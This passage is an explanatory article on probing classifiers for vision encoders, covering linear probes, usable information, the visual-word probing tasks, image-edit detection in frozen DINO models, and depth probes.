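# Probes and visual tests for whether a learned representation encodes a property

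## What does it mean for a representation to encode a property, and what is a probe?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to find out what can be learned from them about the network's input. Probing is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In computer vision, the input is an image, and researchers might probe for the texture of a surface, the distance of an object, or whether two regions belong to the same thing. Researchers commonly say that a representation encodes a property when a probe can predict the property from it. The word "encodes" covers several different claims, and much of the argument about probes comes from confusing them.

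### From pixels to a representation

A computer stores an image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. An image 224 pixels on a side therefore has 150,528 numbers. An encoder is a neural network that takes those numbers and computes new ones in stages called layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to them, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights. The representation of the image at a given layer is the list of numbers that layer outputs. Mathematically, it is a point in a space with one dimension per number in the list.

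A vision transformer, a common kind of encoder, cuts the image into small squares and carries one vector per square, called a patch token, through all its layers. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) uses a small example with 32-by-32-pixel images and 4-by-4-pixel squares, so each image has 64 patch tokens of 192 numbers each. A probe usually takes one vector per image, so the experimenter has to choose a readout, the rule that turns many tokens into one vector. Averaging the patch tokens is a popular readout, but it discards information about where things were in the image.

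Encoders can learn from images that people have labelled, or by self-supervised training, in which the encoder learns from unlabelled images by solving a task made from the images themselves, such as filling in a hidden square. Self-supervised training provides no labels for depth or texture, but a probe can test whether the encoder's representations encode these properties anyway.

### The linear probe

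Take a yes-or-no property, say stripes. Collect images with a label y for each, 1 for striped and 0 for plain. Run every image x through the encoder and record its representation z = f(x). The linear probe then computes

p = σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here w holds one weight for each coordinate of z, w·z is the weighted sum, b is a constant offset, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability of stripes. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average cross-entropy loss,

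L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is close to zero when the probe puts high probability on the right label and grows without limit when it is confidently wrong. For more than two classes there is one weight vector per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Training changes only w and b, while the encoder stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without altering what they measure. They also point out that the loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum and an unlucky starting point cannot explain a poor score. Freezing the encoder also saves computation. With one standard network, they could process about 100 images a second through the encoder, but about 6,000 a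 second through the probe once they had stored the representations on disk.

Scores have to come from held-out images, which were not used to fit the probe or choose its settings. This is especially important when a representation has more coordinates than there are training images, because a linear probe can then almost always separate those images perfectly, even if the labels are random. Alain and Bengio warn that measurements in that situation would be meaningless.

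Accuracy is the share of held-out images that the probe classifies correctly, and it means little without a baseline. If 95 of 100 images are plain, a probe that always outputs "plain" scores 95%. The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 regardless of how imbalanced the classes are.

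Suppose an encoder produces two numbers per photograph. Two striped photographs land at (7, 1) and (−1, 7), and two plain ones at (4, −3) and (−4, 3). Neither number alone separates striped from plain, because sorting the photographs by either one gives the order plain, striped, plain, striped. A weighted sum of the two numbers does separate them. With w = (1.2, 1.6) and b = −5, both striped photographs score +5 (p = 0.993) and both plain ones score −5 (p = 0.007).

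| Held-out photograph | Representation | w·z + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | (5, 2) | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| Striped | (2, 1) | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Plain | (0, 2) | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| Plain | (1, 0) | −3.8 | 0.02 |

With the cut-off at p = 0.5, the probe classifies three of the four photographs correctly, an accuracy of 75%. The AUC is 1 because the probe ranks every striped photograph above every plain one, so a different cut-off would classify all four correctly.

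The probe's boundary is the line where w·z + b = 0, and w is perpendicular to it. The length of w, written ||w||, is 2, so the unit normal is w/||w|| = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points from the plain side to the striped side. Moving a representation one unit in that direction raises the score by 2, more than moving it one unit in any other direction would. Doubling both w and b would make the probe's predictions more confident without moving the boundary, so only the direction of w is worth keeping.

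Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call this normal a concept activation vector, or CAV. To find the direction of "striped", an analyst gathers photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations at one layer, and takes the vector at right angles to the boundary. Their method, TCAV, uses this vector to help explain a network's classifications. They warn that a randomly chosen set of images will also produce a CAV, and the same caution applies to probes in general.

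### Where probing came from

Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on the layers of image classifiers to predict the same classes that the classifiers were learning to predict. They noted that one could also fit probes to other labels. Language researchers had already begun to do this. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

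Researchers developed named probing tasks over the next few years, and Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced ten in *What you can cram into a single vector*. In each task, a classifier had to predict a property of a sentence from its frozen vector, such as the sentence's length, the depth of its grammatical tree or the tense of its main verb. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, with equal numbers in every class. To limit shortcuts, they ensured that no main-verb form in the tense task appeared in both training and test sentences, and they sampled sentences so that tree depth would not simply reflect sentence length.

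The task of predicting the main verb's tense still allowed a shortcut. Averages of word vectors, which ignore word order, did very well on it because in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. A classifier can therefore score highly without any information about which verb is the main one.

### Why "contains the information" is too weak a question

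In information theory, mutual information is a standard measure of how much a representation Z reveals about a property Y. It is defined as I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about Y before seeing Z minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For example, if half of all savannah photographs contain a lion, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given photograph does, and no representation can remove more than that.

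If an encoder computes Z from the pixels X alone, the data-processing inequality gives I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X), so no layer can contain more information about the lion than the pixels do.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) draw an awkward conclusion from this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If a network never assigns the same representation to two different inputs, one can in principle recover the input from the representation, so the representation holds exactly as much information about any property as the input does. They prove this for the language model BERT, and the argument carries over to any image encoder that meets the condition. We therefore know, without running an experiment, that such an encoder's representation of a photograph contains as much information about lions, stripes or depth as the photograph does.

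Yet a probe's error can change greatly from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio fitted probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict which of 1,000 classes a photograph from the ImageNet collection belongs to. The error on validation images was 0.99 at the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last. Some of that fall may be due to the size of the representation. They averaged each channel (one grid of values per learned feature) over the image, so the probe received 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But size cannot explain all of it, because the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six consecutive blocks with 1,024 channels each.

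Information became easier for a linear classifier to use along the way, although the amount of information did not increase and could not have. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point by comparing a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump holds more information, but only the picture helps someone recognize the danger and run. Information can become more accessible even without training. On handwritten digits, passing the images through layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

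*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) turns accessibility into a quantity. An intercepted message in cipher has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but that helps only a reader with the computing power to break the cipher. So fix a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes, and count only the uncertainty that the best member of the family can remove:

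I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z),

where H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in V reaches with Z in hand, and H_V(Y) the lowest it reaches without. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can go up as a network computes. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains why nothing paradoxical is going on: computing features creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The opposite can happen as well. A representation that stores a property in a highly non-linear form, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, may hold a lot of information about it and offer a given family very little.

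A probe's held-out loss is an estimate of H_V(Y|Z). In the invented example the average loss over the four held-out photographs is 0.54 bits, against 1 bit for guessing, which leaves 0.46 bits about stripes that this probe could use. (Four photographs is of course far too few for a real estimate.)

Pimentel and colleagues disagree with the usual preference for simple probes. They argue that if the aim is to estimate mutual information, one should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex, because a weaker one gives a looser lower bound. They are right given that aim, but they acknowledge that a perfect probe would give insight into the language and none into the representation. They end up recommending that the field study ease of extraction, but leave it to others to define.

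The disagreement is therefore about which quantity to measure. Accessibility is the relevant quantity for someone who wants to know what a later layer or a small classifier could extract from a representation, and it is always relative to a family of probes. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk likewise point out that a probe's score reflects both the representation and the observer that researchers fitted to it. Control tasks, which give the probe arbitrary labels to learn, are one attempt to separate the two.

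### Decodable, intended, used

Belinkov complains that studies interpret a good probe score as showing the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information, often without defining any of these terms precisely. These terms cover three separate claims. The first is that the property is decodable, meaning that a stated family of probes predicts it on held-out images better than a stated baseline. The second is that the probe has found the intended property rather than a correlate of it. The third is that the network uses the property, meaning that removing it from the representation would change what the network does.

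A pedestrian on a road can illustrate all three. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied six small vision-language models, in which an image encoder feeds a language model that answers questions about the picture. They used a driving simulator to make pairs of street scenes that were identical except that one had a pedestrian in it, at distances from 5 to 50 metres. For each distance, they trained linear probes on 400 images with a pedestrian and 400 without, then tested them on 50 of each from a simulated town not used in training.

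At the earliest layers of the encoder, the probes did no better than chance at decoding the pedestrian from the average of the patch tokens. By the middle to late layers, they were close to perfect at 5 to 20 metres but clearly weaker at 30 to 50 metres, where the pedestrian covers only a small part of the image. Theodoridis and colleagues specify that by "not encoded" they mean not linearly encoded.

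Because the pairs are matched, the probes can't be relying on the road, the weather or the buildings, but they could be relying on something that appears with the pedestrian, such as a shadow, an upright shape or the simulator's way of drawing clothes. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore tested the probes on 168 real photographs, where accuracy ranged from 81.5% to 97.6% depending on the model. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on a quirk of the simulator. However, the researchers describe these photographs as showing pedestrians at about 5 metres. If every photograph does, the test could not show how often the probes report a pedestrian when there is none.

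They also compared the probe's direction for "pedestrian present" with the direction for "traffic barrel present", and in most of the models the two were more alike than directions for unrelated properties. They take this as a sign that the probes found the general concept of presence. If that is right, a pedestrian probe may partly detect whether something is in the road, which is the wrong property for some purposes.

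To test whether a model uses the property, Theodoridis and colleagues shifted its internal representation along the probe's direction, away from "person", while it was describing a scene. In one published case, the original description had a person walking across a rural road, and the altered one had the road, the cornfields and the red barn but no person. The stop sign also became a yield sign, so the intervention changed more than the person. This shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the network depends on it. To investigate that stricter question, researchers use erasure, which means changing the representation until the probes in question can no longer decode the property.

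A model can also fail to use a property that a probe can decode from its representation. One task was to identify which blinker was on for a truck 5 metres ahead. A linear probe on the last layer of InternVL3.5 was close to perfect, but the model's own answers were close to chance.

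## How can parts of an image be turned into probing tasks?

Sentences are convenient to probe because they are already divided into words. An experimenter can count the words, check whether a given word is present, or swap one word for another and test whether a probe detects the swap. Photographs are not already divided into meaningful units. A single pixel means very little, and someone has to outline the objects before counting them.

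In *Explaining Self-Supervised Image Representations with Visual Probing* (2021), Basaj, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues proposed a way to make the units automatically. They treat an image as a sentence and recurring kinds of image region as its words. This let them adapt several language probing tasks to images and run them on four self-supervised encoders. They later wrote a longer version, revised in 2022, with a different vocabulary and an extra task. The two versions disagree in places, which helps in judging how much the results depend on the set-up.

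### From superpixels to visual words

The procedure starts by cutting each image into superpixels, small connected regions of similar pixels. Basaj and colleagues use SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position, and run it three times per image to get 15, 50 and 80 segments. The 15-segment run tends to produce whole objects, and the finer runs produce object parts and patches of texture. Together, the three runs yield about 145 overlapping pieces per image.

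The word "dog" can appear in many sentences, but no two photographs contain exactly the same superpixel, so the method needs a rule for when two superpixels count as the same word. Basaj and colleagues define a visual word as a cluster of superpixels that lie close together in the representation of GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's human labels.

They take the clustering from ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE looks for the visual concepts that matter to a classifier without asking people to label any. It works on one class at a time. For police vans, say, the steps are:

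1. Take 50 photographs of police vans and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, about 7,250 segments in all.
2. Place each segment on a plain grey background at the size the classifier expects, and record its representation at one layer.
3. Sort the representations into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
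4. Keep only the 40 segments nearest to each centre. At most 1,000 segments survive.
5. Discard clusters that come from too few photographs or have too few members. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the photographs. It also stays if they come from more than a quarter and there are over 50 of them, or if there are over 100 of them from any number of photographs. (These counts have to refer to the cluster before step 4 trims it.)
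6. Give each remaining cluster a TCAV score, which estimates how much the concept matters to the classifier's decision.

Asphalt appears in nearly every photograph of a police van, so its segments form a cluster that step 5 keeps. If only one van stands on grass, the grass segments may well form a cluster too, because they look alike, but step 5 removes that cluster.

People can see that the segments in a cluster belong together, but they agree less about how to describe the cluster. Ghorbani and colleagues showed about 30 participants sets of six image segments, five from one cluster and one intruder. On average, participants found the intruder in 14.9 of 15 questions, compared with 14.6 of 15 for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When participants had to describe a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. ACE can also return near-duplicates,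 such as wavy, calm and shiny ocean, which it found as three separate concepts in one class.

Since ACE produces more than a dozen concepts per class, the vocabulary quickly becomes unmanageable. For the 2021 paper, Basaj and colleagues restricted themselves to 55 classes of animals, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and fruits. They kept the 100 concepts with the highest TCAV scores, with at least one per class. For the longer version, they cut about 18,000 concepts to about 6,000 and merged these into 50 visual words, each covering about 120 concepts on average. Merging should combine the three ocean concepts, but it also makes every word much broader than an ACE concept.

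To label a new image, the researchers cut it into superpixels, pass each one through GoogLeNet and assign it to the closest visual word. An image contains a word if at least one of its superpixels is assigned to it. This step is less careful than ACE, which discards segments that don't fit any cluster. Here every superpixel gets a word, even when the closest one is a poor match, so some labels will be nearly arbitrary.

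### The five tasks

With these labels in hand, four of the tasks have a direct counterpart in language.

| Task | Question about a sentence | Question about an image |
|---|---|---|
| Word Content | Which of 1,000 chosen words does it contain? | Does it contain this visual word? |
| Sentence Length | How many words does it have? | How many different visual words does it have? |
| Character Bin | How many letters does a single word have? | How large is a single superpixel, or what shape is it? |
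| Semantic Odd Man Out | Has someone replaced a noun or verb? | Has someone replaced a superpixel? |

For Word Content, Conneau and colleagues picked 1,000 mid-frequency words and used only sentences containing exactly one of them, so the probe chooses one word out of the 1,000. Photographs contain many visual words, so Basaj and colleagues train a separate yes-or-no probe for each word and average the AUCs. They also point out that the task requires more in images than in text. Matching letters is enough to find a printed word, but finding a visual word requires recognising that regions with different pixels are of the same kind.

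Sentence Length counts the different visual words in an image. The researchers treat this count as a stand-in for how complex the image is. They count different words instead of all words because SLIC cuts every image into roughly the same number of pieces. They illustrate the extremes with images that have fewer than 13 different words and images that have more than 42. They divide the range into five bins of equal width and calculate, for each bin, how well the probe ranks images in that bin above the rest.

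Character Bin is about one superpixel at a time, so the encoder receives a single superpixel on its grey background. In the 2021 paper the label is the number of pixels that are not grey, in six bins. In the longer version it is compactness, which compares a region's area A with its perimeter P:

C = 4πA / P².

A circle of radius r has area πr² and perimeter 2πr, so C = 4π²r² / 4π²r² = 1, the highest possible value. For a square of side a, C = 4πa² / (4a)² = π/4, or about 0.785. The side length cancels out, so large and small squares get the same value. A strip four times as long as it is wide has C = 16π/100, or about 0.50. The second version of Character Bin therefore tests for shape, whereas the first tests for size.

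Semantic Odd Man Out, or SOMO, tests whether a representation encodes that something does not belong. In one of Conneau and colleagues' examples, "ploy" becomes "spoonful" in a sentence about whether something was real or a ploy. The visual version replaces a random superpixel with a similarly shaped one that comes from another image and belongs to a different visual word. The probe must distinguish altered images from unaltered ones.

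The longer version adds Mutual Word Content, which concerns visual words that tend to appear together. Its attraction coefficient expresses how strongly words go together. Two common words will share many images by chance, so a simple count of shared images would be a poor measure of this. Suppose wheels appear in 20% of photographs and asphalt in 30%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 6% of photographs, so only a figure above 6% suggests that they attract.

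### What the probes found in four encoders

Basaj and colleagues tested MoCo v1, SimCLR v2, BYOL and SwAV, four models from 2019 and 2020 that share the ResNet-50 architecture and learned from ImageNet photographs. MoCo v1 and SimCLR v2 are trained contrastively to give similar representations to two altered copies of one photograph and different representations to different photographs. MoCo v1 compares each image with stored representations of earlier images, whereas SimCLR v2 processes up to 4,096 images together and compares them with one another. BYOL uses no comparison images. SwAV sorts representations into clusters and learns to predict which cluster an image belongs to.

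The probes are logistic regressions on the encoder's next-to-last layer. These are the 2021 results, with each encoder's "target accuracy", which is how often a linear classifier on the same frozen encoder picks the right ImageNet class.

| Encoder | Target accuracy | Word Content (AUC) | Sentence Length (AUC) | Character Bin (AUC) | Odd Man Out (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 0.790 | 0.868 | 0.937 | 0.559 |
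| SimCLR v2 | 71.7% | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.964 | 0.625 |
| BYOL | 72.3% | 0.795 | 0.876 | 0.961 | 0.615 |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 0.761 | 0.838 | 0.956 | 0.530 |

The researchers conclude that the encoders represent much about which visual words are present and how complex an image is, but little about whether its parts fit together. They were surprised that SwAV, the best of the four at classifying photographs, has the lowest Word Content score, and they infer that semantic knowledge contributes only partly to classification accuracy. In the longer version, Word Content scores vary from 0.793 to 0.811 across the same range of target accuracies.

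The first conclusion is reasonable, because an AUC near 0.8 is far above guessing and comes from ImageNet's separate validation images. The inference about accuracy is much weaker. Word Content scores span only 0.039 in the 2021 paper and 0.018 in the longer version, and the 2021 results table gives no margins of error. Four encoders are also too few to give much evidence for or against a correlation. Even a perfect match between the Word Content and accuracy rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

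Language research had a better basis for this kind of comparison because Conneau and colleagues related probe scores to performance on practical tasks across more than 40 sentence encoders. They found that Word Content correlated positively with every task, while Sentence Length correlated negatively with most of them. Vision may be different, but it is at least as likely that four encoders with nearly identical Word Content scores are too few and too alike to show a relationship that exists. Even a correlation would not show whether the concepts the framework finds are critical to performance on the target task, a limitation that the follow-up *Which Visual Features Impact the Performance* points out.

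The highest scores in the table, for Character Bin, are also the least informative. In the 2021 version, the label is the number of non-grey pixels, which a few lines of code could count without an encoder. Basaj and colleagues class this as surface information. The scores are still useful because they show that the encoders retain this information without being trained to, but they don't measure whether the encoders recognise what is in the superpixel.

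For Sentence Length, the researchers also examined which bins the probes confused. BYOL did worse than the others on simple images, while SwAV did unusually well on them despite having the lowest overall score. The average over bins hides these differences. A photograph with many different visual words usually also has many edges and colours, so a probe could score well from general busyness without any information about which words are there. The results table has no baseline to check for this, such as a probe on simple edge counts or on an encoder with random weights.

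### Which words are easiest to find?

An average AUC over 50 or 100 visual words also hides large differences between the words. When Basaj and colleagues asked people to look at the words in their 2021 study, people saw distinct, non-uniform textures in the five that the probes predicted best and more uniform textures in the five worst. The researchers suggested that self-supervised representations may be biased towards patterns. They also found that MoCo v1 did better than the other encoders on words with non-uniform textures, while the other three were above average on uniform ones.

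In the longer version, they took a more principled description from David Marr, a neuroscientist who argued that vision builds its representation of a scene in stages, from edges and local contrasts to surfaces to solid shapes. A study with forty participants linked the visual words to six features from Marr's theory, including texture, lines, shapes and forms. The probes reached higher AUCs for words associated with lines and forms than for those associated with textures.

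The 2021 study pointed to texture and the later one to lines and forms, but the two findings may be more compatible than they sound. A patch of zebra skin has a distinct, non-uniform texture and also consists of lines, so what people report depends on the choices they are given. The vocabulary also changed between the studies. In both, bland, uniform regions were hard to detect, which is not very surprising, since a stretch of clear sky could be the background to almost anything.

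Neither study can show that an encoder prefers one feature over another. Visual words that people associate with lines may also be larger, more common or closer to the centre of the photograph, and any of these could make them easier to decode. To separate texture from shape, an experimenter must vary one while holding the other fixed.

### Detecting a replaced region

The odd-man-out task is the most ambitious of the five because its answer is supposed to depend on how the parts of an image relate to one another. Its scores are also the hardest to interpret, whether low or high.

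Basaj and colleagues concluded from low AUC scores (0.530 to 0.625) that self-supervised representations do not retain information about consistency well, and they called this a possible risk. But when SLIC cuts an image into 80 pieces, an average piece covers just over 1% of the image. ResNet-50 then averages its last grid of values over the whole image before the probe receives them, so a change that is obvious in one corner of the grid could disappear.

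The result also depends on where the replacement is made. In the 2021 paper, the researchers replaced a random superpixel. In the longer version, they favoured superpixels near the centre of the image, and the result changed. Photographers usually put their subject in the middle, so a central replacement is more likely to damage the main object, while a random one often swaps one bit of background for another. The encoders were the same in both versions, so a good part of the score must depend on the edit.

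A probe that does well may have detected that the new region makes no sense, or that it was pasted in. A superpixel from another photograph has its own lighting, sharpness and colour, and there is an abrupt edge where it joins the new image. Basaj and colleagues matched the shape of the replacement, which doesn't remove the edge. Their inspection of individual cases fits this worry, since the SimCLR v2 probe did relatively well on changes that people easily notice and worse on blended ones that left the large areas of texture and colour undisturbed.

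Conneau and colleagues guarded against the equivalent problem in text by choosing replacement words that formed pairs with their neighbours about as common as the original pairs. A classifier that used only single words and word pairs then scored 39.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored 81.2%. No sentence appeared in both its original and its altered form. Even so, one encoder with random weights reached 73.3%, and most of the trained versions of the same encoder scored between 73.2% and 73.6%. The untrained encoder labelled 83% of the sentences as altered, although only about half of them were, and its score doesn't show that it encoded which words made sense. Since this problem arose even in a carefully designed text task, the visual task certainly needs an untrained encoder for comparison.

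More recent work makes the seam look less decisive. Kumar, Jain and Kainz (2026), in *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer*, looked for edited regions in the patch tokens of DINO encoders, a widely used family of self-supervised vision transformers. They did not train a probe. They made a copy x′ of each image x with a fifth of its fine detail removed, ran both through the frozen encoder, and measured how far each patch token f_p turned:

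s(p) = 1 − cos(f_p(x), f_p(x′)).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a token that keeps its direction scores 0. Tokens in edited regions tended to change direction more. The score was tested on 80 photographs in which an image generator had replaced one region. With the largest DINOv3 encoder, it ranked edited patches above unedited ones with an average AUC of 0.903. A specialised network trained on example masks reached 0.912.

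As a control, Kumar and colleagues ran the method on the original photographs, treating the same regions as if they had been edited, and got an AUC of 0.697. Edited regions often contain objects, which produce stronger responses even without an edit, so only about half of the method's apparent improvement over guessing comes from the edit.

They then tried two older ways of inserting a foreign patch without a generator. Mixing the patch directly into the image gave an AUC of 0.850, and Poisson interpolation, which also adjusts the patch to join its surroundings smoothly, gave 0.855. Smoothing the seam did not lower the AUC, which suggests that the seam was not the main clue. This does not show that the encoder registers a violation of meaning, because the test measures sensitivity to losing fine detail, and a transplanted patch can differ from its host in sharpness or noise throughout, even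 with no visible edge.

The surroundings matter, however, because the AUC fell from 0.903 to 0.735 when the researchers cut the image into crops and encoded each one separately. In all sixteen DINO-family encoders they tested, the best layer was between 80% and 94% of the way through the network. The information that the odd-man-out probes could barely recover from a single averaged vector is thus easy to recover from the patch tokens of newer encoders. The encoder, the edit and the readout all differ from those in the 2021 experiments, so we can't tell which of the three explains the improvement.

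*Dimensional Coactivation for Representational Consistency in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same idea to faces, testing whether frozen DINOv3 represents the eyes, mouth and nose as parts of one coherent person. The method compares the regions one coordinate at a time. After calibration on one collection of deepfakes, it scored 0.91 and 0.93 on two others without further training. Reducing the comparison to a single similarity number removed the signal, another sign that the result can depend on the readout. But deepfakes also contain blending traces, so the doubt about pasted superpixels applies here too.

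### Whose vocabulary?

All the Word Content labels come from GoogLeNet. Basaj and colleagues chose a network outside the comparison because clustering superpixels in SwAV's representation would have given SwAV an obvious advantage on the resulting tasks. They also recognized the drawback of testing unsupervised encoders with labels from a supervised network.

A Word Content score measures how well one can recover GoogLeNet's grouping of image regions from another encoder, so an encoder that groups regions in a different but equally sensible way will score lower. The TCAV filter adds to this bias because it keeps only concepts that help predict ImageNet classes. For example, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for basketball photographs was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs they inspected.

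*Learning Representations by Predicting Bags of Visual Words* (2020) had already offered an alternative by taking visual words from a self-supervised network and training a second network to predict which words an image contained. That vocabulary would also favour encoders that resemble its source, as GoogLeNet's does. The sensible check is to build vocabularies from several different networks and see whether the encoders' ranking holds. With gaps as small as 0.018, I am not confident that it would, and neither version's ranking deserves much weight until someone has run this check.

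Newer methods show that a set of concepts taken from one encoder can miss concepts that another represents. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the concepts of several encoders and finds some that are active in only one of them. Concepts specific to DINOv2 involve depth, perspective and geometry, such as corners or the top face of a box. Concepts specific to SigLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with text, respond both to a thing and to its printed name. Clusters of superpixels that GoogLeNet represents similarly are unlikely to group a photograph of a thing with its printed name.

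*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) uses no outside vocabulary and instead learns 32,000 concepts from DINO's own features. It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Some of the concepts that matter for classifying an object respond everywhere in the image except on that object. No cluster of similar-looking superpixels would correspond to such a concept. Because the vocabulary comes from one encoder, it cannot serve as a neutral standard for evaluating others. People also still have to work out what each of the 32,000 concepts represents.

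### The same tasks on newer encoders

Recent studies have kept the questions behind the visual-word tasks but replaced the automatic labels with more trustworthy ones. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) uses a task similar to Word Content, called Object Part Identification. The probe must identify which part of an object a patch shows, such as a dog's head or a horse's tail. The labels come from a dataset with detailed outlines of 194 kinds of part across 16 kinds of object, of which the study uses seven. The task is demanding because a patch of brown fur could belong to a leg or a neck, and only the rest of the animal shows which. The outlined parts also have names already, so nobody has to guess what a cluster means.

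*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) trains linear probes on averaged patch tokens from 100 objects. It compares every score with a permutation null, the range of scores that probes reach with shuffled labels. The probes recover quantities well but score low on tasks about individual parts and their relations. Most of the main encoders score close to the null on two tasks, which test the symmetry of a silhouette and whether colours connect.

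In one of its tasks, the probe predicts the difference between two objects as three numbers. The probe's average error per number is about 1.3, compared with 2.3 for always guessing the mean, but it gets all three numbers right in at most 4.4% of cases. Sentence Length calls for similar caution, because a probe can reach a high AUC by separating sparse images from crowded ones without identifying the pieces in them.

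Some encoders process text as an image of printed words, so for them the comparison between images and sentences is literal. *Pixology* (2024) runs the original Sentence Length and Word Content tasks on such models, with the same six length bins and 1,000 words. *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) uses LINSPECTOR, the suite of word-level tasks that Character Bin came from, to test for properties such as grammatical case in five languages.

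Surface clues are also a problem with printed words, since a longer word makes a wider picture. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) handles this by also training probes on plain rectangles and subtracting their score from the score on real text. It also shuffles the labels, which lowers the probes' scores to about chance. Unlike shuffling, the rectangle control can detect a clue that correlates with the label but has nothing to do with language. A similar control would be easy to add to the visual-word tasks. Filling every superpixel with its average colour would preserve the layout of the image and remove the texture. If a Sentence Length probe scored as well on those images as on the originals, it would not need the visual words.

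## What do probes show about depth, position and object grouping?

A visual-word label describes a whole photograph, so a probe can predict it from a single vector. Depth, the distance from the camera, varies from point to point in a scene. Averaging the patch tokens, even with learned attention weights, would merge near and far points into one vector. Researchers therefore use dense probes, which take all the patch tokens and predict a value for every patch or pixel. Other properties, such as whether two patches lie on the same car, are relations between patches. Researchers test for these with pairwise probes, which take two patch tokens and predict how they are related.

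Both kinds of probe get far more labels from each image. A 37-by-37 grid has 1,369 patches, which form 936,396 pairs. An average over so many predictions can look excellent even when the probe fails on the most important cases.

### Depth and surface direction

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested 26 published versions of vision encoders trained with ten methods. They expected a 3D-aware representation to encode the shape of the visible surface and to represent the same point similarly from different viewpoints.

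For the surface, they trained one probe to predict depth and another to predict the surface normal, the direction that points straight out of the surface. In indoor scenes, the depth probe divides the range from 0 to 10 metres into 256 bins. For each pixel it predicts a probability p_i for every bin, and the predicted depth is the weighted sum of the bin centres c_i:

depth = Σ p_i c_i.

If the probe puts half its probability at 2 metres and half at 3 metres, the prediction is 2.5 metres.

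Each probe is a small nonlinear convolutional network that combines features from three stages of the encoder, such as layers 6, 9 and 12 of a 12-layer transformer. El Banani and colleagues argue that we can reasonably expect classes to be linearly separable, but have no such reason to expect it of geometry, which may also be spread over several layers. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) applies a similar idea to the newer DINOv3, combining features from several layers, centred on the last, to estimate depth. A larger probe can compute more of the estimate itself, so the scores are better for comparing encoders than for judging any one of them alone.

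The table shows selected results. A depth prediction counts as correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, and a predicted surface normal if it is within 11.25 degrees of the true one. CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images with their captions. MAE (masked autoencoder) learns by filling in hidden patches, and Stable Diffusion is an image generator.

| Encoder | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Normals, rooms |
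|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.4% | 68.8% | 62.0% |
| DeiT III (image classifier) | 86.9% | 59.7% | 39.6% |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.6% | 51.9% | 58.3% |
| CLIP, convolutional | 78.1% | 45.2% | 43.5% |
| MAE | 67.9% | 36.3% | 44.6% |
| SigLIP | 63.8% | 36.5% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, transformer | 52.1% | 25.0% | 28.9% |

DINOv2 did best, although it wasn't trained to estimate depth. Its developers used several existing datasets to guide their choice of training photographs, including the dataset of room photographs in this test. That may have helped it in rooms, but it also did best on objects. It beat MiDaS, a network trained specifically for depth, which used a larger encoder and reached 78.7% in rooms. The probe replaced MiDaS's usual depth decoder, so the ranking doesn't show which complete system estimates depth better.

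The CLIP transformers did so badly that El Banani and colleagues think the probes trained on them mostly picked up rough regularities, such as the floor at the bottom of the picture being close. The predicted normals looked blurry but roughly correct in rooms and were clearly wrong on objects, which appear in many more poses. The results tables don't include a probe that received only the position of each patch. This would be a useful baseline because it could learn the rule about floors without any information about the image.

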